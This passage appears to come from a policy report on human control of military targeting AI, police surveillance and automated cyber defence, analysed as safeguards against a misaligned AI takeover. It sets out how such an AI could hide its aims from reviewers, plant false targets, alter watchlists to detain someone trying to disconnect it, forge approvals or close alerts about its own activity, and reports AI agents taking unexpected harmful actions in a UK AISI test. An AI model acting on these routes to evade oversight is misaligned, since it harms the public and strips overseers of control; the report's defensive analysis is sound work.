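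The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help to expose a misaligned model, because odd recommendations that might look like an accident in one command would point to a fault in the shared software if they appeared in five. But the records would have to come from somewhere other than the model, because a model that wrote its own explanation for each target could give a believable reason for a dishonest choice.

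The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and assigned the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds this year. The office would have to confirm that systems work "against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who try to fool the weapon. Testers would need different methods to detect whether the weapon itself was trying to deceive them.

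None of this is law yet. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the act would support the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. If the human judgement provisions drop out of this year's act, they could return. Most of their wording comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

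### Nuclear command

The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

Other American commitments on nuclear weapons appear in several documents. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The following month, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies to remove people from steps critical to those decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", so that ban has presumably lapsed. The Pentagon's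 nuclear policy or the new memorandum's classified annex may contain a similar ban.

An AI that cannot launch a missile might still provoke a launch by faking an attack. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his superiors depended on his report. If one AI had merged the satellite and radar data before he saw them, he might have been unable to check one against the other.

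A president might have less than ten minutes to decide after a real warning. A ban on machine decisions would offer little protection in that time if every warning passed through the same faulty model. A misaligned AI would probably gain little from a nuclear war that destroyed its own power supply and data centres, but a false alarm might help it distract the armed forces.

### Two more years in Geneva

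International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, including the basics of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding.

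The members then held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

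A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Most states therefore seem to want a treaty, but it would protect few people from Russian or American weapons if those two governments did not join.

The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could make an AI takeover considerably harder, although the Red Cross proposes it for humanitarian reasons. An AI that wanted to hold a country by force would need weapons that work against people, and a navy's missile interceptors would be little use to it. A ban on unpredictable weapons would help less, because a model that hides its aims may look predictable until it acts. A treaty limited to weapons that engage targets without further human intervention would also not cover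 decision-support systems.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi reached a separate understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the Geneva conference was meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for superintelligence.) He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his remarks and a vaguer account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control.

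VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Its scope is also uncertain, because the first part of Bessent's wording covers any military decision and the second only major actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They have also yet to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, so a general who approves a month-long campaign could count as "involved" in every strike that follows.

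Compliance would be hard to monitor even with a detailed text. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone strike looks much the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. Either side could remove the approval step with a software update. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The agreement may still help officials in both countries who want to keep people in these decisions, since they can now cite their own president.

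### Minutes per target

Reviewers can stop a bad attack only if they have time to examine it, information that did not come from the software, and the power to refuse. Their time depends largely on staffing. Suppose the US military processed the 5,000 targets a day that one official credited to Maven. A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift without breaks, would have 2.9 minutes per target (20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes in total). Spending half an hour on each target would take 209 reviewers. At the actual pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, the original 20 would have about 42 minutes for each.

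Israeli officers have described much quicker approvals. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published testimony from six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, though the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that speed, three reviewers could approve 5,000 targets in a day.

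The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military has an interest in defending its procedures. In both accounts people approve the targets, and the main difference is how much those people checked. Records of the time spent on each target would settle much of the dispute.

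The power to refuse also depends on what superiors reward. One officer told the *Guardian* that commanders constantly pressed his unit for more targets. An analyst in such a unit may be free to reject any name on the list, but rejecting too many would make him look slow.

### When every source agrees

More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something new. Suppose a wrong target has a 20% chance of getting past each of two checks. If the checks are independent, it gets past both 4% of the time. If both rely on the same faulty sensor data, the chance could be close to 20%. A misaligned AI that controlled what both reviewers saw could raise it to nearly 100%.

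On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and its crew shot the plane down, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board concluded that a short delay would probably have saved the plane, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

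On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the unit was reacting to a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to a ready state but had not decided to shoot. The launchers fired because the system was in automatic mode.

People can mislead a reviewer without any software. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. He gave permission to fire, his men attacked the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI that flagged contradictions between sources might have prevented the mistake, though he still wants people to decide whether to kill in ground combat. This could work well if the AI reported contradictions reliably,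 but a misaligned AI could hide them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with 135 people in one experiment and 423 in another. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, judged whether one of them was an enemy, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants weren't soldiers and no lives were at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over to a war.

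Training may not be enough for people to catch an AI's mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group that received sound advice throughout scored 85%, while the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. Doctors who had learned about AI still missed many of its mistakes. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

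For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short course could therefore make an army's reviewers worse at checking AI advice if it turned sceptics into confident beginners.

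People are also bad at noticing what a machine leaves out. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a flight simulation. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events that mattered, while those with an aid noticed 59% of the same events when it failed to flag them. If a misaligned AI left its own data centre off a target list, reviewers would see no entry to reject and might miss the omission.

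### The Pentagon's record with its own guidance

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on military AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report of 14 October 2026. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations.

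Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction, so a project can ignore them without breaking a rule. The lack of a clear answer on monitoring is still worrying, because a misaligned model that behaved well in tests might misbehave only in use.

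The office that is supposed to help these teams had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations on staffing and a charter for the council but had not carried them out by 22 October.

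In a speech at SpaceX in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". That view may be reasonable for a program that sometimes mislabels a truck, but it would be very dangerous to apply it to a model with hidden aims.

### Whether a supplier can impose limits

If the Pentagon's own checks are weak, a company might try to impose limits by contract. Anthropic tried this in 2026, when it refused to drop its restrictions on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

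The Pentagon has a serious argument for demanding that Claude be available for any lawful use. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and soldiers could die if a supplier withdrew a system during a war. The argument for Anthropic is that developers may know their model's weaknesses best, and that "lawful" is a loose limit because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons.

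Anthropic sued after the government moved to end federal use of Claude and label the company a supply chain risk, a designation intended to prevent sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the dispute was still open in June, when Trump's memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but a competitor may take the contract.

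The memorandum also affects who could switch off a misaligned model. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Civilian developers can usually switch off their own models, but under this policy the developer of a military model would have to persuade the government to act, even if its engineers discovered the danger first.

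A remote switch held by a company is also dangerous, because a hacker, a disloyal executive or a misaligned AI inside the company could use it to disarm a country. Taking the switch away from the company is therefore defensible if the government has a reliable one of its own. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. But the Pentagon may not have enough people who could recognise a misaligned model and stop it, given how few staff its responsible-AI office has.

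### Approval against a system that wants to be approved

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, set out to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. It was written to guard against malfunctions and mistakes. Random errors recur, so testers can find them by checking a sample. If 10% of 5,000 targets are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one wrong target. A misaligned AI might need only one false target among the 5,000, and the same sample would have a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the tester would have to recognise that it was false.

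Approval rules are therefore weak against an AI that is still hiding its intentions. It could follow every procedure and get a human signature for each harmful attack. Accountability for a strike gives a commander good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't help much either, because he can't check evidence he never sees.

The rules offer more protection once an AI acts openly. People who knew that a model had turned against them would stop approving its targets, so it could not use weapons that needed their approval. This works only if the weapon physically needs a person to operate. If approval is just a message on a network, an AI that controls the network might forge it, but it would find it much harder to do the work of an absent ground crew.

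Moving people from "in the loop", where they approve each strike, to "on the loop", where they monitor the AI and can intervene, would remove much of this protection. An AI that needs approval for each of 100 strikes cannot continue if people stop answering, but one that people only monitor can carry on until someone stops it, and it might be able to block the signal to stop or crash the monitoring screens.

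The Senate committee's list of requirements contains no minimum time per target and no limit on how many targets one person may approve. Such limits would be easy to write and audit. Separate sensor feeds for reviewers would be more expensive, but they would make it harder for one model to control everything a reviewer sees. Officers outside the targeting system could also slip false targets into the queue and count how many the reviewers approve. A capable misaligned model might learn to recognise the planted targets and warn the reviewers only about those, so the officers would have to make them look exactly like real targets.

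## What police and domestic security agencies have handed to machines

Anyone who uses an army to seize a country must then control its people every day to keep it, and police do most of that work. Software now does much of their watching and searching, and increasingly suggests whom to question and where to patrol. Officers still make almost every arrest. There seems to be no public record of a police force letting a machine decide by itself to use force on a person.

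### Watching

*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. They record far more than police could watch, so local forces are buying software that interprets the footage. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) describes a system from the camera maker Hikvision that lets officers search footage by typing a description, such as "a woman wearing a red hat". The previous version could search only from a picture. Other new systems send an alert when a crowd forms or someone lingers by a bridge.

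The upgrade is patchy because local governments are short of money. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted Rmb900,000 for 175 cameras with the new software, or about Rmb5,100 each. At that price, replacing a tenth of China's cameras would cost about Rmb360 billion, more than the Rmb300 billion that analysts think the authorities spent on the first generation. Some police forces therefore keep their old cameras and add a local server that analyses the video.

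Procurement documents show only what police wanted to buy. The political scientist Minxin Pei, who used local yearbooks to piece together much of what outsiders know about Chinese surveillance, warns that the technical details are highly classified. *The Sentinel State* (Pei, 2024) concludes that Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on people and organisation.

Drones let police watch areas that fixed cameras don't cover. Police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had deployed more than 560 drones over 4,200 square kilometres (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *The party's AI*). That is about one drone for every 7.5 square kilometres, though the count comes from the police unit that flies them.

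### Identifying

British police forces publish much better figures for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a deployment in May 2026. Cameras turned each face into a set of measurements, and software compared these with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. When the software found a possible match, it alerted an officer in a van, and other officers walked over and questioned the person. They let the first man go, but handcuffed a second and waited with him until another van arrived.

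The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* gives figures for two smaller forces.

| Force | Period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | Year to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
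| Hampshire and Isle of Wight | Year to October 2026 | 406,001 | 26 | About 15,600 |
| Suffolk | August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | About 20,600 |

Two of the four arrests in Suffolk came during a deployment in which the system produced no alerts, so the officers presumably made those arrests based on their own observations.

London's police put their false alert rate at 0.0003%, because the system wrongly flagged 10 people out of more than 3 million. That rate is so low mostly because so many innocent people walked past. The share of alerts that were false is a more useful measure. If every arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1% were false. This is still a good result, but the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people were black. The police called the sample too small to show bias. Their figures also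 leave out wanted people whom the system missed.

Officers check each match before they act, but they can miss a false one. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest.

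An AI that could alter a watchlist might exploit this weakness. It could get police to detain an engineer on her way to disconnect it, and a ten-hour detention might be long enough. The officers would believe they were doing ordinary police work, so the AI would not need robots or disloyal officers.

### Deciding whom to pursue

Software has had the most influence over whom police detain in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has persecuted the Uyghurs. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data about residents and flagged people as suspicious. According to a leaked official bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials detained 67% of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and placing 706 in criminal detention.

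According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the platform misidentified people or wrongly rated them as high risk, but superiors ordered police to follow it without question. People carried out every detention, but their involvement protected almost nobody. An automated system can hold great power over a population even when humans do all the physical work, if their commanders forbid them to disagree with it.

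Shanghai's "206 System", which the technology company iFlyTek developed, advises later in the process on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he is. Two academics with inside access found that detention and bail decisions drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data or accuracy rates behind it.

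Some newer Chinese systems look for people who might cause trouble. AsiaNews (2026) reports that the warning signs include long-term unemployment and staying at home for more than seven days, though it is unclear how many of the systems will come fully into use.

Such predictions can be very inaccurate. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 crime predictions that software had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 0.5% matched a crime that someone later reported. Officers there could ignore the software, so its errors did limited harm. If officers had to obey such a system, the same error rate would send them after many innocent people.

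### Dispatching officers and writing reports

Chinese police increasingly use software to choose where officers go. In 2020 a police newspaper described how a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street with a known fugitive and alerted officers, who arrested him within 17 minutes. In 2025 many local police bureaus announced that they had added language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often for command and dispatch. The bureaus have a reason to sound modern, and few explain how much the models do.

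A system that Lenovo introduced in March 2025 can carry out decisions about running a city as well as suggest them. Weber says that the first two cities to adopt it were Yichang and Wuyishan, where people still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. In his hypothetical example, an officer tells such a system to prevent another protest, and it bars the participants from public transport and confines their cars to one district. Neither city has reported using the system this way.

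American police send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. Chula Vista, California, has done this since 2018. A pilot flies the drone to the scene, looks at it and tells officers what to expect, and sometimes no officer needs to go. WIRED counted nearly 10,000 police drone flights there between July 2021 and September 2023, or about 12 a day.

Police also use software to draft reports. Axon's Draft One uses a language model to turn body-camera audio into a written account, which the officer then edits. A randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no significant time saving, although Axon sells the tool as a way to save time. Since January 2026 California has required police to disclose that AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft. Prosecutors and judges may know about an arrest mainly through the report. If a dishonest model drafted it and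 nobody kept the first draft, they would have trouble finding out what the officer had changed.

### Arrest and physical force

Robots patrol some Chinese streets. In March 2025 police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, which works alongside drones, four-legged robots and driverless cars. According to Weber, such robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and Chinese police describe them as "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

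Tokson (2025) seems to contradict this, writing in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that some Chinese robots knock suspects over or fire nets at them. The two accounts could both be true if an officer gives the command. Tokson calls the machines semi-autonomous but does not say who decides to fire the net. Chinese secrecy makes it impossible to rule out that software sometimes makes that decision.

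American police have already used a robot to kill, though officers made every decision. On 7 July 2016 a gunman murdered five police officers in Dallas. After hours of failed negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him.

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that would have let police robots carry explosives when lives were in imminent danger and other options had failed or would not work. Only a few senior officers could have approved their use. After a public outcry, the board reversed its decision a week later and sent the question back to a committee.

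Later American cases have involved less force. In Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024, officers used a remote-controlled robot to release tear gas at an armed man and then pin him down. Laws on such machines vary by state and city. North Dakota, for instance, banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban tear gas or Tasers.

Among known cases, the Israeli army may have come closest to automating force against civilians. The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that the army had installed robotic guns overlooking a refugee camp in the occupied West Bank. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the target, and a soldier decides whether to shoot. Letting the software fire without a soldier might take only a small technical change.

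Tokson proposes that the law never let a police robot kill to defend itself, since a city can replace a robot. When someone else's life is in danger, a human operator should normally direct any deadly force. American law excuses some non-deadly force because officers feel fear, pain and confusion. He would also restrict robots' use of non-deadly force, because they do not feel these things.

Most police robots are still far from replacing an officer. New York's police tried a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and ended the trial within months. The robot weighed about 400 pounds and could not climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it.

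### What the law requires of human checkers

The European Union's AI Act bars an organisation that uses AI to identify someone remotely from a face or another biometric feature from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule would probably have helped Choudhury, though two people comparing the same similar faces can easily make the same mistake.

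The Act lets EU or national lawmakers exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the rule if the lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the organisations with the most power to act on a match. The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems of this kind, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them all to 2 December 2027.

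Stricter limits on live identification have applied since February 2025. Police may scan faces in public spaces in real time only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a listed serious crime. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. They may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of the system's output alone. The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

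Britain has no equivalent statute. In 2024, London's system mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother. He and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the city's policy, but the High Court dismissed their case on 21 April 2026, finding that the revised policy placed sufficient legal limits on the police. A few weeks later, police used the technology at a protest for the first time, at an anti-immigration march in London.

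The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, audited five forces in England and Wales and made 107 recommendations. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) reports that Greater Manchester Police received a "limited" rating for searches of stored images. The force had no policy for using the national police database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

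All of these checks assume that the stored picture belongs to the person named beside it. If a misaligned AI replaced a wanted man's photograph with a government minister's, two careful officers could compare it with a picture of the minister taken on the street and correctly confirm that the faces matched. To discover the swap, someone would have to compare the database with older records that the AI could not reach.

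### How many officers it takes to hold a country

China has about 2 million uniformed police for 1.4 billion people, or 1.4 per 1,000. That is enough because most people obey most of the time. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 troops per 1,000 residents where a population is resisting, though it cautioned that the right number depends on the situation. By that rule, China would need 28 million troops. An AI that ruled openly might face resistance almost everywhere, so a force large enough for ordinary policing could be far too small.

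Surveillance could reduce the number of police officers needed to stop a protest by finding organisers before a crowd forms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police need 2,000 officers to break up a protest of 10,000 people. If software identifies its 50 organisers a week earlier and each arrest takes four officers, 200 officers can prevent the protest by arresting them all at once. Perhaps 40 would be enough if they spread the arrests over several days.

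People do much of the surveillance work in China today. Pei estimates that general informants make up 0.7–1.1% of the population, or 9.8–15.4 million people. The state also keeps 7.3–12.7 million people on two watchlists. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch a single target. At that rate, watching even 7.3 million people would take more than 36 million watchers, so the authorities can watch only a few people this closely. Cameras that followed the rest could remove that limit.

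The best evidence that the substitution works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched Chinese police purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. Police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The study therefore used weather that tends to make protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest where police already had more of the technology. Facial recognition bought by other parts of government had no such effect. Police agencies that bought more also hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

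These results suggest that surveillance can replace some officers, but they don't show that it can replace most. The researchers also say they do not credit AI with China's political stability as a whole. Their data come from a country where people knew that police could act on what the cameras recorded. Cameras might deter far fewer people if there were no officers to send.

Surveillance also fails against sudden mass action. In November 2022 thousands of people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Two years later, tens of thousands of students cycled by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, mostly for fun. Officials had watched the rides for weeks but were still surprised by their popularity. Neither movement depended on a few organisers whom police could have arrested in advance. Pei thinks another 1% of the population turning to protest or other anti-government activity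 could overwhelm the present system.

Digital restrictions can sometimes replace arrests. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 people red, mostly customers of failing banks who wanted to protest about their frozen savings. A red code barred them from trains and many public places. Officials gave the order, and the authorities later punished five of them, but software enforced it without officers having to catch anyone. An AI that controlled payments, transport and phones could do the same on a much larger scale, though it would still struggle to stop people who walked to the protest and left their phones at home.

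### Arrests and local command

In all these systems, police have automated the search for people much further than the arrest. London's fixed cameras in Croydon, for example, are useful only if someone can respond to their alerts. Officers can monitor the cameras remotely, but the force says it switches them on only when officers are nearby, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*.

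A misaligned AI would have the same problem if it acted openly. It might know where every opponent was, but it could not detain any of them unless officers kept following its alerts. Some officers might, out of fear or because they did not know where the orders came from. If many refused, as soldiers have done during coups, the AI would need machines that could enter a building and restrain people without killing them. That is harder than hitting a vehicle with a drone, and no police force has a fleet of machines that can do it.

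Officers also often answer to local commanders. England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, and the United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. Even in China, local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security, and cities have bought systems that often cannot exchange data. Local command may therefore be a safeguard, because an AI that took over one city's dispatch software would not automatically control the next city's.

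China's leaders are trying to remove some of these divisions, partly because they don't trust local officials to report bad news. Weber says the authorities can already monitor more than a fifth of the population through two regional systems, and he expects a national command centre soon. Hundreds of police bureaus with separate commanders could also eventually send out patrols on the advice of the same DeepSeek model, and they would then repeat its mistakes.

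## Automated cyber defence and the power to disconnect an AI

Before police can disconnect a dangerous machine, someone has to notice the danger and identify the machine. A misaligned AI would act through networks, so the first person to notice might well be someone who monitors a network. On 28 July 2026 the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected unusual data transfers from its research systems. The team investigated and found that AI agents had taken unexpected and potentially harmful actions during a routine cyber test, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test*. AISI later called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

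Cyber defenders can often act against an AI sooner than soldiers or police can, by cutting its connections or cancelling its passwords. They can't arrest anyone, but they protect the networks that carry orders to everyone else. An AI that ran a country's cyber defence would control both the warning systems and much of the early response, even if every soldier and police officer were human.

### From the first log to the last repair

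Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides the work of a security operations centre (SOC) into collecting data, detecting threats, sorting alerts, investigating them and responding. He thinks AI is changing every stage. Somebody also has to restore service after the response. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed centre most commonly had 2–10 people, and that 79% of centres ran around the clock.

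Software was collecting data automatically long before language models existed. A program on each monitored laptop or server records logins, new programs and network connections, then sends these logs to a central database. People choose which machines to cover, and they leave large gaps. Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, and only 45% said their security operations centre even partly monitored devices such as industrial controllers and building systems.

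Other software compares the logs with known attacks or with normal behaviour and raises an alert if something looks wrong. In the 2026 survey, 86% of practitioners said their team responded to alerts from software that guards individual machines, 78% to automatic alerts from the central database, and 77% to reports from ordinary users. User reports could matter a great deal if the detection software were disloyal, because an employee can phone about a strange message on her screen without relying on that software.

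Analysts then have to sort the alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that an enterprise gets more than 3,000 a day and that many organisations leave nearly half uninvestigated. Ten analysts working eight hours each without a break would have 1.6 minutes per alert, though a company with that many alerts may well employ more people. AI agents can merge duplicates, look up related records and close alerts that seem harmless. Microsoft, for example, sells an agent that checks emails staff have reported as suspicious and, according to the company, resolves false alarms by itself.

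The remaining alerts need investigation. An agent can search the logs and draft a timeline of what happened, which an analyst should check. Crowley worries about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", a problem that automation bias would make worse.

If the intrusion looks real, the centre isolates the affected machines or revokes the stolen credentials. The pressure to act without human approval is strongest here because attackers move quickly. CrowdStrike, a security company, claims that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. An analyst who needs ten minutes to read an alert would be in time to stop the average intruder but far too late for the fastest. Microsoft's Defender software can therefore cut off a device or disable an account during an attack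 without waiting for approval. An analyst can reverse the action afterwards, which makes mistakes less harmful and automation easier to accept. Microsoft says Defender acts only when there is high confidence that an attack is under way. There seems to be no independent survey of how many centres let the newer language-model agents take such actions without approval.

Recovery is slower and still depends heavily on people. Technicians rebuild machines from clean copies, change passwords and check whether the intruder left anything behind. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to its online services on 27 November 2026 and later confirmed a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, although IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a finding from a completed forensic investigation. Some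 services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

Most security operations centres have not organised their work around AI. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. The benefits look modest so far. The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report covered roughly 200 centres, and according to Cybersensus, 10% of respondents said AI had delivered excellent value, while 71% said it had delivered some value or none. Managers may not know how much authority the tools have. In a separate SANS Institute survey (2026), half of leaders believed they had a formal programme for governing AI, but practitioners disagreed.

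### Deciding what counts as an incident

An AI that sorts security alerts controls which events people hear about, and it could mark the traces of its own activity as harmless. In a company where analysts already leave half the alerts unread, they would be unlikely to notice one more closed alert.

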